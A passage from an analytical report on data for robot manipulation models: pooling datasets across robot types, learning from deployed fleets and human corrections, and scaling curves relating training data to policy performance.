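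A separate output layer for each robot avoids padding. The shared part of the network processes the images and the instruction, and a small final layer converts the result into seven values for one arm or eight for the other. But each new robot needs a new layer and some data to train that layer. In *Ropedia W0*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to two rival systems. Their own model predicts future video instead of choosing actions. They give it each robot's movements as a skeleton drawn on the camera image, so both arms in the example would become lines in a picture. However, in the public recordings the calculated skeletons often missed the robot's hand, and annotators had to correct many of them manually.

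The last remedy is to identify the robot body for the model with a label, either a name in the written instruction or a code learned during training. Yuan and colleagues tested both in simulation with an early version of their model. The average success rate was 62.7% without a label, 61.2% with a learned code and 63.4% with the name in words. A structured prompt that included the recording's frame rate raised the average success rate to 65.9%. The label may add little because the cameras already show the arm.

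Showing the model a few moments of its own recent movement helped more, with a success rate of 70.9%. But this version used ten calculation steps to produce each set of actions. With the four steps that the other versions used, it scored only 63.3%.

Some developers avoid aligning the actions by hand. The survey *Physical AI* describes CrossFormer, which trains on data from diverse robots without manual alignment, and UniVLA, which learns a compact action code that the robots share. According to the survey, comparisons between such models are unreliable because the amount of data from the target robot varies.

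### From RoboNet to Open X-Embodiment

*RoboNet* (Dasari, Ebert and colleagues, 2019) was an early pool of about 162,000 episodes from seven robots at four institutions, with 113 camera arrangements. The robots mostly made random movements, so the data was easy to collect but limited to pushing, grasping and moving objects. For every episode, the dataset records changes in the gripper's position and rotation, measured from the robot's base.

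The team trained a model to predict the next camera images for a given series of actions. To move a cup, the software compared many possible series and chose one that the model predicted would bring the cup to its goal. The researchers then left one robot out of the pool, trained on the others, and adapted the model with a few hundred episodes from the missing robot:

| Robot | Few hundred own episodes | More own episodes | Pool plus few hundred own |
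|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kuka | 10% | 30% (1,800 episodes) | 40% |
| Franka | 20% | 35% (8,000 episodes) | 40% |
| Baxter | 33% | not tested | 58% |

The Franka did at least as well when trained on the pool plus 400 of its own episodes as when trained on 8,000 of its own. The five-point difference could be a single success if each version had 20 attempts, so it doesn't show that the pool was better. But even with an equal result, the laboratory would have needed to collect 7,600 fewer episodes.

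In 2023, O'Neill and colleagues released Open X-Embodiment, which converted 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one file format. Franka arms were the most common robots, while the xArm and Google's robot contributed the most episodes. Most of the skills involved picking up and placing objects. The team used the seven-value gripper format, normalised each dataset and chose one camera view from each, but did not align the coordinate frames.

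The researchers trained two existing models, RT-1 and RT-2, on pooled data from nine kinds of robot arm and called the new versions RT-1-X and RT-2-X. RT-1-X had 35 million parameters. RT-2-X had 55 billion and had already been trained on web images and text. The researchers ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

On five small datasets, they compared RT-1-X with the method that each dataset's creators had developed for their own robot. RT-1-X did better on four, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms, which would be a rise from 40% to 60%, for example. With large datasets, the results were mixed:

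| Test | Creators' method | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled | RT-2-X, pooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | not given | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Pooling lowered the small model's score on all three tests, including a 19-point drop on Google's robot. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1-X was too small to learn from so much varied data. RT-2-X beat RT-1 on only one of the three tests, although they write that it outperformed RT-1 without that qualification. That gain may not come from pooling, because RT-2-X had nearly 1,600 times as many parameters and had also trained on web data. The team did not report results for an RT-2 trained on the WidowX data alone, for comparison.

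Another test isolates the effect of pooling much better. The team gave Google's robot tasks with objects and skills that appeared in Bridge, a dataset from the WidowX arm, but not in the Google robot's own data. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. When the team removed Bridge from the pool, RT-2-X fell to 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on that one dataset. The robot gained skills from another arm's data, but pooling didn't help it with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%. O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots that were absent from the training data.

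In 2024 Physical Intelligence trained *π0* on all of Open X-Embodiment combined with the company's own recordings. Its engineers weighted the sources, setting how often training drew on each one instead of leaving this to its size. Some recordings had written labels for segments of about two seconds. Before post-training, the base model could do many tasks only crudely. Under this approach, the pooled model only has to reduce the amount of new data that a specialist needs, and doesn't have to beat a specialist immediately.

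### Qwen-RobotManip's case for alignment

Yuan and colleagues argue that engineers have to align datasets before adding more of them helps, because the model otherwise uses its capacity to reconcile their different conventions. Their template has 80 slots, with 29 for each arm and 22 in reserve. An arm's 29 slots hold seven joint angles, nine values for the gripper's position and orientation, one for how far the gripper is open, and 12 for the joints of a robot hand. The seven-joint arm from the example would fill 17 of these slots, and the six-joint arm would fill 16.

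They also express gripper movements relative to the camera. A movement of three centimetres to the right in the picture then has the same values on any arm, however its base is oriented. This requires knowing the camera's exact position and lens properties. Liu and colleagues report that many public robot datasets lack reliable camera calibration. For recordings without it, the Qwen model uses movements relative to the robot's base instead.

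The training data comes from open robot datasets and human video:

| Source | Hours |
|---|---:|
| Robots, real and simulated | 11,420 |
| Human video | 1,933 |
| The same kind of video, converted to 15 robot bodies | 24,808 |

The total of about 38,100 hours overstates the amount of separate experience. The converted recordings are copies of the 1,933 hours of human video, with a simulated robot in place of the person's arms and about 13 hours of copies for each original hour. More than 3,600 of the robot hours come from simulation. That leaves fewer than 10,000 hours of distinct real recordings. The team also used only three of the 60 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, chosen for quality. The copies did improve results in the hardest simulated test, where a model trained on robot data alone scored 54.7%. Adding raw human video raised the score to 55.0%, and adding the copies instead raised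 it to 58.7%.

To test the main claim, Yuan and colleagues trained three versions of the model on 1% to 100% of the data. One used the full method, one had the template but no camera-based movements, and one joined each robot's values into a list and padded it. They measured prediction error on 154 unseen tasks across 15 robot types. In both versions with the template, the error fell steadily as the data grew. The padded lists gave higher and erratic errors for gripper movements. A consistent template therefore seems to be enough for more data to help, while the camera-based format mainly improves gripper control and transfer between robots.

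The clearest evidence for that transfer comes from physical robots. The team trained the model further on 6,000 demonstrations from a two-armed CobotMagic and 130 from an ARX robot. It then tested the ARX on four tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting paper balls in a bucket, for which there were no ARX demonstrations:

| Version | Successes in 40 attempts |
|---|---:|
| Full method | 22 |
| Template without camera-based movements | 5 |
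| Padded lists | 3 |

These differences are far too large to be chance. The ARX still had a few demonstrations of other tasks, however. In simulation, the team also trained the model further on one robot, the AgileX, and then tested it on others without any demonstrations from them in this last stage:

| Robot in the test | Joint angles | Camera-based gripper movements |
|---|---:|---:|
| ARX, six joints | 37.6% | 42.9% |
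| UR5, different joint arrangement | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Franka, seven joints | 1.8% | 5.9% |

The ARX is similar to the AgileX in shape and reach. The Franka has an extra joint and a longer reach, and the policy almost always failed on it. Alignment made the numbers consistent, but the policy still had to learn how a different arm looks and which positions that arm can reach.

On RoboChallenge, a benchmark of 30 tasks on four real robots, the full model succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 37% for the next-best general model in the team's comparison. These models differ in much more than alignment, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of alignment alone. The team measured that effect in its own smaller training runs. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests in unfamiliar conditions were simulated.

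### When pooling makes a policy worse

Negative transfer occurs when data from other robots makes a policy worse than it would be without that data. RT-1-X's results on large datasets are one example. In RoboNet, adding more robots reduced the benefit of pooling, which is a related problem. A model for the Baxter robot succeeded 58% of the time when pretrained on the whole pool, but 83% of the time when pretrained only on data from the Sawyer, a similar-looking robot. These percentages are consistent with seven and ten successes in 12 attempts, so the evidence is weak. Dasari and colleagues suspected that their models, with 5 to 75 million parameters, were too small for the full pool. O'Neill and colleagues explain RT-1-X's results the same way.

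Model size doesn't explain every case. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compares training a separate model for each legged robot with training one model for all of them. Both approaches used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored attempts without making new ones. The shared model performed worse on average. It substantially improved results for four quadrupeds but made them much worse for two humanoids, the Unitree H1 and G1. The pool contained little data from robots with similar bodies to the humanoids.

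The harm appeared only when the researchers pooled data from different robots and much of it came from poor attempts. Training each robot alone on the poor data didn't cause the harm, and neither did pooling expert data. Autonomous collection produces many failed attempts. These can help train the robot that made them, but in a large pool they may hurt the training of robots with different bodies.

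Yuan and colleagues found the most extreme case when they mixed extra image-and-text and robot data into the final stage of training and measured how well the model followed new instructions in simulation. With the full method, the extra data raised success from 71.6% to 75.8%. Without the camera-based movements, it lowered success from 35.0% to zero. This result supports their claim about alignment more directly than the RoboChallenge score does, because the same kind of data helped one version and hurt the other. *X-Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier methods for adding human demonstrations also sometimes did worse than training on robot data alone.

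Selecting data carefully can reduce the risk. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) tests matched demonstrations, in which different robots do similar tasks in similar settings. Matched demonstrations helped a new robot more than adding variety did, especially when the robots had different shapes. A developer could therefore gain more from repeating a few tasks on two robots than from collecting a larger set of unrelated tasks.

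Even closely related data only partly substitutes for data from the target robot. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes 400 demonstrations of clearing a table, 7.45 hours in all, recorded with a UR5 arm. Training on these demonstrations improved an ARX robot's performance on the task, but data from the ARX itself worked better.

How much a robot gains from other robots' data also depends on how much data it already has. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) covers three robots. The humanoid had little data of its own and gained the most from the others' recordings. But the training method for relating the robots' movements helped the humanoid less, perhaps because its body was so different.

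### How much pooling can add

Pooling increases a developer's data in a single step. A company with 1,000 hours of its own could add 10,000 public hours and have 11 times as much. If laboratories then published another 2,000 hours the next year, adding them would increase its total by only 18%. Competitors can add the same public hours, so summing companies' totals can count the same data more than once and overstate how much robot data exists.

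The pooled hours are also worth less than hours from the developer's own robot. In the RoboNet test, about 93,000 episodes from other arms replaced at least 7,600 from the Franka, or roughly 12 for one. At that rate, 10,000 pooled hours would be worth about 830 hours of the robot's own data. This is only an illustration, since the test used small models and random movements. Pooled data could be worth much more for a skill that the robot has never recorded, as the Bridge data was for Google's robot, or it could make a humanoid perform worse if the pool came from four-legged robots.

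The public pool is still small compared with what a large operation can collect. Excluding simulation, Qwen-RobotManip draws on at most 7,800 hours of robot data. At its reported rate, the Wuhan training centre could collect that much in 78 days, or that much plus the equivalent of ABC-130K in about 114 days. Many of the older recordings need repair or lack camera calibration, so the usable total is lower. Laboratories could make future pooling easier by recording units, coordinate frames and camera positions at the start, when this takes minutes.

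The largest collections are mostly private. Generalist AI reports far more hours from wearable devices than the whole Qwen mixture contains, and NVIDIA's teleoperated hours for GR00T 2 are three times the mixture's real-robot data. A company has good reason to keep such recordings private, because they cost a lot and a competitor could train on them for almost nothing. Physical Intelligence could add all of Open X-Embodiment to its own data, but university laboratories can't use a company's recordings unless it releases them. Pooling several large companies' collections could bring a one-time gain far bigger than anything the public datasets offer.

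## Learning from robots that are already at work

A deployed fleet adds recordings every working day, while a pool of existing recordings grows only when somebody releases more. Customers also cover much of the cost of collection because they pay for the robots' work. But robots can collect data this way only once they work well enough that customers will pay for them.

### The deployment loop

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small version of the loop. For two weeks, a robot arm on a wheeled base scanned shelves in Stanford's East Asia Library. A full inventory takes five librarians about nine months, so the library does one only every 10 to 15 years. The robot scanned 2,103 shelves and saved the staff an estimated 18.7 hours.

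The robot photographed each section of shelf, and a vision-language model listed the titles and call numbers. Software compared each list with the library's catalogue and kept only the photos whose titles and order matched closely enough. The team then retrained the model on everything kept so far. Its accuracy at identifying books rose from 32.0% to 71.8%. People still had to help the robot, including 12 times on one day when the shelves were unusually low.

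The catalogue checked the labels almost for free, which few other jobs allow. The data also taught the model to read book spines, while the arm simply moved through preset heights. A fleet that handles objects has to learn movements as well, so its loop needs more steps:

1. The robots do paid work and log their images, movements and outcomes.
2. Software selects unusual moments, such as failures or near misses.
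3. People take over when the policy struggles, and the log marks which actions were theirs.
4. Engineers retrain the policy on the selected recordings and older data.
5. They test the new policy and send it to the fleet.

Software can also alert a person to intervene before a robot fails. *Physical AI* describes Sirius-Fleet, which does this by predicting whether the robot's next actions are likely to fail. For the last step, the survey lists replay testing (running the new policy on recorded situations), staged deployment (installing it on a few robots first) and release gates (holding it back if it misses a set standard). This caution is worthwhile because an update reaches every robot. If a fleet handles 100,000 parcels a day, a policy that drops one more parcel in a hundred causes 1,000 extra daily drops.

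### Why corrections can teach more than fresh demonstrations

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the standard method for learning from corrections. The policy runs, a person takes over when it goes wrong, and engineers add the person's actions to the training data. They then retrain the policy and repeat, because the new policy makes different mistakes.

Suppose a policy takes a minute to fold a towel and fails one time in five because it picks up two layers instead of one. A skilled operator rarely makes that mistake, so an hour of new demonstrations may contain 60 good folds and no examples of recovering from a double-layer grab. If the operator instead watches the policy for an hour, they see about 12 failures. Correcting them at ten seconds each adds only two minutes of human action to the data, but all of it addresses the mistake the policy makes.

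Collecting those two minutes of data takes an hour of the operator's time, unless the operator can watch several robots at once. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate that collecting 100 corrections took about 3.9 worker-hours, compared with 2.0 for 100 demonstrations. Their robot had two arms and handled a marker pen with 20-joint hands.

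With the same number of episodes, corrections gave higher success than demonstrations across the four tasks where the team could use them. On the task of passing the marker between hands, a policy trained on 200 demonstrations succeeded 10% of the time. Fifty corrections raised this to 65%, and another 50 raised it to 70%. Each batch took about as much effort as 98 demonstrations. The first batch probably helped more than 98 extra demonstrations would have, since the original 200 had achieved so little. The second added one success in 20 trials, which could be chance.

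The operator also has to take over smoothly. If the operator's fingers are open when the robot's are closed, the robot's hand jumps, and the robot learns the jump from the recording. Zhu and colleagues return the robot to a position from before the failure, let the operator match its pose, and blend the robot's hand commands with the operator's over two seconds. This doesn't work for rotating the marker within one hand, because the robot can't put the marker back where it was.

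The rest of a corrected run is useful too. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports average progress on folding a box and hanging a jacket:

| Training data | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrections only | 6.82% | 47.27% | 69.77% |
| Whole corrected runs | 6.82% | 50.68% | 79.77% |

Training on whole runs also lets the policy learn from what it did right and from what happened before and after the correction. A fleet that uploads only the seconds of human control would lose this information.

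### What the XR-2 study shows

XR-2 is a robot model for household work. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, trained it on 531.7 hours of teleoperation and about 1,000 hours from handheld grippers. They measured the effect of more demonstrations and of more corrections on folding clothes:

| Training data | Success at folding |
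|---|---:|
| 30 hours of folding demonstrations | 34% |
| 120 hours | 84% |
| 160 hours | 82% |
| Demonstrations of ten sub-tasks | 58% |
| The same, plus one round of corrections | 74% |
| Two rounds | 82% |
| Three rounds | 93% |

The last 40 hours of demonstrations produced no measurable improvement. Xu and colleagues argue that this was because the remaining failures began in situations that skilled operators never get into. By contrast, three rounds of corrections cut the failure rate from 42% to 7%.

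The team also gave weak sub-tasks more of the corrections. If there are N sub-tasks and sᵢ is the success rate on one of them, its share is:

shareᵢ = 0.05 + (1 − 0.05N) × (1.05 − sᵢ) / sum of (1.05 − sⱼ) over all sub-tasks

If folding succeeds 58% of the time and each of nine other sub-tasks succeeds 90% of the time, folding gets 18% of the corrections and each of the others gets about 9%. The guaranteed 5% helps keep the policy from getting worse at what it already does well.

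However, the two curves start from different policies. The corrected policy had trained on a mixture of sub-tasks, and it needed two rounds to match the results of 120 to 160 hours of folding demonstrations. Each round also added training time, which could account for some of the gain. Xu and colleagues don't report how many hours the corrections took, so we can't calculate the improvement per hour. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, presents the result as support for targeted corrections "rather than an unrestricted scaling claim". That seems right. A direct test would start with the policy at 84% and use the next 40 hours for corrections instead of demonstrations.

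### Learning from the fleet's own successes

Corrections require people who are ready to take over, and a developer can't add skilled operators as easily as robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests training fleets of up to 96 two-armed AgiBot robots. As the researchers added robots, the gains from corrections levelled off on two tasks and reversed on a third. They suggest people could no longer monitor and correct enough runs, though the data had also changed.

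Their alternative uses the robots' successful runs as the examples to imitate. When a robot fails, software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of the run, searches other robots' successful runs for similar moments, and uses those moments more often in training. The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box was 79.2% before this training, 86.7% after training with 16 robots, and 98.3% after training with 96. Without the search, training with 16 robots lowered the rate to 64.2%.

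Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much as 16. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes, or roughly once per 35 hours for each robot. People still labelled every outcome and reset the scenes. Like the practice runs of *π∗0.6*, these were test tasks without paying customers. The result shows that a large fleet can learn without new corrections, but not that customers would tolerate failures while the robots learn.

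*SOP* (2026) describes robots that continually send data from their runs, along with corrections, to a central computer and receive updated policies. This shortens the delay between an event on a robot and the policy update that follows. An operator doing paid work would have to weigh that speed against the time needed to test each update.

### Ambi's parcels and Waymo's taxis

Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels in American warehouses with suction cups, is the clearest commercial example in object handling. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), by company co-founder Goldberg, reports that the machines collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. That is about 193,000 hours at one package every seven seconds, a believable pace for a sorting machine. *PRIME-1*, a January 2025 company post by Satish,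 Mahler and Goldberg, gives a similar total of over 200,000 hours and more than 80 deployed machines. These are the company's own counts.

The robots first learned to grasp in simulation. In A3's interview *Ken Goldberg* (2025), Goldberg says that a success rate above 90% was enough to make them worth buying. The company originally kept the logs partly for maintenance and only later saw their value for training.

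Ambi used 20 million of the logged images to train PRIME-1, a model that learns the 3D shape of a scene by reconstructing one camera's view from another's. It had 19% lower error than the company's previous models at estimating depth and 16% lower error at predicting whether a grasp would work. Training on public images instead of Ambi's own raised the depth error by 23%, so data from the job helped. These figures measure errors on test images, not dropped parcels, although Goldberg says picking improved too.

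Accounts differ on how much of its data Ambi used. Satish and colleagues say about 10%, or 20,000 hours, while Goldberg says 1% in the interview. MHL News' *AI Foundation Model for Warehouse Robots* describes the same 20 million images as spanning 150,000 hours, which doesn't contradict the other figures, because a sample can span a long period while containing only a little of it. By either estimate, most of the data was still unused, and Satish and colleagues name cost and computing power as the limits. For this one job, Ambi could already collect recordings faster than it could train on them.

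Goldberg also argues that working robots help a company move into related tasks, and gives Ambi's newer package-stacking machine as an example. Images from sorting helped it model packages in 3D. But the machine learned its stacking strategy by practising in simulation, so the sorting robots supplied only part of what the new task needed.

His other example is Waymo, whose taxis carry passengers in several American cities. People help remotely when a car meets an unfamiliar situation, and the recordings help engineers add skills such as merging onto highways. This is an encouraging example of the loop, but driving has a big advantage. A person can drive a car with sensors at normal speed long before the software is ready, and the car records the exact steering and braking. A person controlling a robot arm remotely is usually much slower than someone working by hand. Driving also mostly means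 avoiding contact with things, whereas a robot that folds laundry has to touch them.

### Robots in homes and factories

There is much less evidence from humanoids. The American-Norwegian company 1X opened orders for its NEO home robot in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. In July 2026, Mielnik still expected it to reach American homes at the end of the year (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that a factory in California is making the robots and that customers outside the US will wait until at least 2027.

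In an early press trial, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, while a person controlled every movement. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot alone. For harder tasks, the owner books a session with a 1X employee who controls the robot through a headset, and the session also trains the model. Most of the first home data would therefore come from teleoperation in customers' houses. Collecting it would take as much operator time as in a training centre, but 1X would get far more varied rooms and the customer would pay for the robot.

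| Company | What reports document | What the company promises or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ambi | Parcel-sorting machines in commercial use, with company figures for hours and packages | Further skills trained on production data |
| Waymo | Taxis in several cities | Wider use of the same loop |
| 1X | Orders, production and a trial under remote control | A robot that learns from customers' homes |
| Tesla | Optimus robots partly under remote control at an event in October 2024 | General-purpose humanoids |

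Ambi Robotics says it now has hundreds of robots in production. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, has told customers that training its robots for most tasks will require remote control, according to BGR. Recordings from Figure's Index app don't count as deployment data because no robot does the task. None of these humanoid projects has yet published a total of hours from paid work that can be compared with Ambi's.

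### How much of a fleet's data is new

A fleet can record a great deal and learn little from it. A simple formula separates the two:

new information = robots × working hours × share logged × share that is new

Here are two invented fleets:

| Fleet | Robots | Hours a day | Share logged | Share new | New hours a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parcel sorters | 1,000 | 16 | 100% | 0.1% | 16 |
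| Robots in varied homes and shops | 50 | 6 | 50% | 20% | 30 |

The sorters log 16,000 hours a day and the other fleet logs 150, yet the smaller fleet adds almost twice as much new information. Developers have no standard way to measure what share of a fleet's data is new. One rough estimate is the share of moments when the policy predicts badly or needs help.

This share falls as a fleet repeats the same work. According to *The Art of Grasping*, a Berkeley profile of Goldberg reposted by Ambi Robotics, the company's robots handle a predictable range of mostly flat, smooth packages and can't yet pick up just any object. Sorting another million similar parcels won't teach a robot to lift a cup by its handle. Goldberg also says that thousands of factory robots work around the clock, but companies save little of the data, partly because welding and painting hardly vary.

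A fleet of robots that all repeat one job is good at finding rare problems within that job. Suppose one package in 10,000 has a torn corner that defeats the suction cup. At seven seconds a package, one machine encounters such a package about every 19 hours, while 80 machines together encounter about four an hour. The company can soon train on hundreds of examples, and this training makes sorting more reliable but does little for other jobs.

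### What keeps recordings from reaching the developer

Robots must be more reliable where their mistakes do more harm. In a warehouse, Goldberg says, robots can fail on several percent of grasps because a worker can pick up what they drop. In a factory, a dropped silicon wafer may cost tens of thousands of dollars, and at home a robot may spill hot soup on somebody. Developers can therefore deploy robots earliest in warehouses. But robots would meet the greatest variety in homes, so they learn relatively little from each hour in a warehouse.

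Bandwidth limits how much of a robot's recorded data developers can collect. If three cameras each produce 4 megabits a second after compression, a robot records 5.4 gigabytes an hour. Eight hours of recording comes to 43 gigabytes, which would take almost five hours to send over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would produce 86 terabytes a day. Sending only a minute around each of ten unusual events reduces a robot's daily upload to under one gigabyte. But software on the robot has to recognise those events, and the developer can't later examine footage that wasn't kept.

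Customers may refuse to let the recordings leave the building. A video from a warehouse can show addresses, order volumes and the layout of the site. The warehouse owner may also object if its recordings improve robots that a competitor rents. Contracts therefore need to settle who owns the recordings, whether the robot maker can train a shared model on them, and what happens when the customer leaves. A customer could reasonably ask for a lower price in return for its data, which would make the data more expensive than it first appears.

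The privacy risk is greater in homes. BGR reports that a NEO operator can see and hear through the robot. According to SMARTmania, the owner has to schedule each session and give the operator access, lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control, and the software blurs people. The owner can also mark rooms off limits, but then the robot can't clean them. As with wearable cameras, blurring hides only part of what is private, and a guest may not know what the coloured lights mean.

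Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, describes a "social contract" in which people who buy the company's NEO robot in 2026 expect to provide data from their homes. Sharing is still optional, though. Owners who refuse reduce the share of robot use that is logged, and those who agree may not be typical. If people with small children or relatives who need care opt out more often, the training data will underrepresent the homes where a robot's mistake could do the most harm.

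### Whether engineering or general models should come first

Goldberg proposes to address the shortage of data by getting robots into paid work with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers split the job into parts, such as locating a package, choosing a grasp and planning the arm's path. They use learning where it works best and calculations from geometry and physics elsewhere. They can test, repair or replace each part separately, which makes it easier to reach the reliability customers require. The robots then collect data as they work, and the company expands into similar jobs. Goldberg expects robots to spread this way from warehouses to factories, then to hospitals and homes.

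He accepts that models trained end to end, to turn camera images directly into movements, will eventually do better, as Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" implies for AI in general. But he disagrees about how soon. He would bet against humanoid helpers within two years and isn't sure they will arrive even within ten. Since current datasets are tiny next to the 100,000 years in his comparison with language models, he thinks waiting for a general model would leave robots without their best source of data.

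People who expect general models sooner can answer that his path is slow too, because engineers have to build each new application, and the data from one may help little with the next, as Ambi's stacking machine suggests. Robots running a general model could start many different jobs at once and collect varied data from the beginning. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. Sixteen two-armed AgiBot robots shared one pretrained policy across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. Training the policy on the robots' own runs and occasional corrections, typically for a few hours, brought average success to 95%.

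That is impressive for one policy, but a machine that handles a package every seven seconds and fails 5% of the time would need help about 26 times an hour. Ambi's robots drop a package only a few times an hour, according to Goldberg. Engineering has the better record so far on simple, high-volume work. A general model may be the only practical way to start on jobs too varied to engineer piece by piece, if customers can tolerate its early mistakes or people can correct them cheaply.

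The two approaches also overlap. Ambi now trains a large general-purpose vision model inside an engineered system, and Wang and colleagues still rely on people to supply the initial data. The strongest evidence for general models would be a customer who keeps paying for one across several jobs without engineers having to rebuild the system for each.

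## Measuring what additional data buys

A developer who pays for another year of data collection has to guess how much it will improve the robot's policy. A scaling curve, which shows how measured error or task success changes with the amount of training data, can reduce the guesswork. Most of the large curves for robots date from 2025 and 2026, and most come from companies that also sell robots, robot models or the chips that run them.

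### How a scaling curve is made

Researchers cut one large dataset into nested subsets, so that each bigger subset contains all the smaller ones. With 8,000 hours of recordings, they might use 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 hours and keep the same share of kitchens, shops and workshops in each. They pretrain a separate copy of the model on each subset, then post-train all the copies on the same task data with the same settings. Finally, they test every copy on the same held-out tasks, which were absent from pretraining. If the 8,000-hour copy does best, the extra hours are the likely reason, because the copies otherwise differ only by chance.

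The test can measure prediction error or task success. To measure prediction error, a program compares the model's predicted actions with the recorded ones in held-out episodes. This needs no robot, so it can easily cover thousands of moments. Measuring task success takes a robot, an object to handle and somebody to reset the scene, so researchers often make only 10 or 20 attempts per task.

For its GEN-0 model, Generalist AI describes the relation with a power law:

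L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error after post-training, and D is the amount of pretraining data, which the company counts in action trajectories. Researchers fit the constants D_c and α to their measurements. D_c is the amount of data at which the error would equal 1, and α sets how quickly the error falls as D grows. Doubling D multiplies the error by 2^(−α). With α = 0.2, that factor is about 0.87, so the error falls by about 13%.

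Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. If α is 0.2, that is 2⁵ = 32 times as much, so a developer with 10,000 hours of data would need 320,000. Halving the error again would take more than 10 million hours. This value of α is only an illustration, because Generalist AI gives the formula without its constants. The company says developers can use the formula to calculate how much task data they can save by adding pretraining data, but nobody outside the company can do that without α and D_c.

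### Variety against volume

In 2024, before anyone had hundreds of thousands of hours of data, Lin, Hu and colleagues varied the objects and rooms in the training data to learn how best to use an operator's time. As *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, a policy's ability to handle new situations followed an approximate power law in the number of environments and objects, while extra demonstrations soon stopped helping.

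Suppose an operator has time to record 1,000 demonstrations of putting a mug on a saucer. They could record all of them with one mug in one kitchen, or record 50 in each of 20 kitchens, with a different mug in each. The second dataset should prepare the policy much better for a new kitchen. XR-2's plateau, where the last 40 hours of folding demonstrations added nothing, fits this pattern.

Most of the newer curves measure volume and variety together. The video that Zheng and colleagues used covers 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects in about 20,000 hours, or roughly two hours per scene. A 1,000-hour sample contains far fewer scenes, so larger samples add scenes as well as hours. A company that recorded 20,000 hours in 100 kitchens couldn't count on the same improvement.

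The kind of variety may matter too. Generalist AI compared several pretraining datasets, including two from the same partner labelled "objects" and "skills". Pretraining on the "objects" set gave about 4% more prediction error on dexterous tasks than pretraining on the "skills" set. The company doesn't explain the labels or give the size of either set, so this is only weak evidence that new movements help more than new objects.

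### GEN-0 and the value of task data

Generalist AI pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data and post-trained each on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on all 16 sets. Different people had collected the pretraining and post-training data in different places, so the model couldn't do well just by memorizing a workbench from the pretraining data.

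The company then ran the policies on robots in blind A/B tests, which compare two versions without telling the evaluator which is which. With only 5.6 hours of task data for post-training, versions with more pretraining succeeded more often. But more task data still helped, and the best results, up to 99% success on certain tasks, came from combining the full pretraining dataset with all the available task data, more than 550 hours.

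The 1-billion-parameter version of GEN-0 stopped improving early, while the 6- and 7-billion-parameter versions kept benefiting from more data. A plateau can therefore mean that the model is too small, and a developer who sees one should try a larger model before cancelling further collection.

### EgoScale's 20,000 hours

Zheng and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, ran a more detailed experiment with egocentric video. They pretrained the same model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then post-trained each version directly on robot demonstrations. The robot had two arms and human-like hands with 22 joints each. Its five tasks were rolling a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except shirt rolling, which had 20.

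The average task completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of data to 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives credit for partial progress, so it isn't the share of attempts the robot finished. In the card task, for example, the robot earned 0.5 for picking up a single card without placing it. The researchers trained each version twice and usually gave each policy 10 trials per task, which is enough to show a large rise but not small differences between similar amounts of data.

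Prediction error on 2,000 held-out episodes of human video followed a different formula from GEN-0's:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Each doubling of D subtracts about 0.002 from the error, whereas a power law would remove a fixed percentage. The line fits very closely, with an R² of 0.9983, but it is based on only five points.

The formula can't be right as printed. Zheng and colleagues define D as hours, but the formula then gives a negative mean squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. If D counts thousands of hours instead, the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015 across the experiment, which is plausible. Even then, the formula predicts zero error at about 3 million hours, so the actual curve must flatten before that point.

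The researchers report "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true per doubling of the data but not per hour. If the completion score rose evenly, each doubling added a little under 0.1. The first doubling took 1,000 more hours of video and the last took 10,000, so each hour in the last doubling raised the score about a tenth as much as each hour in the first.

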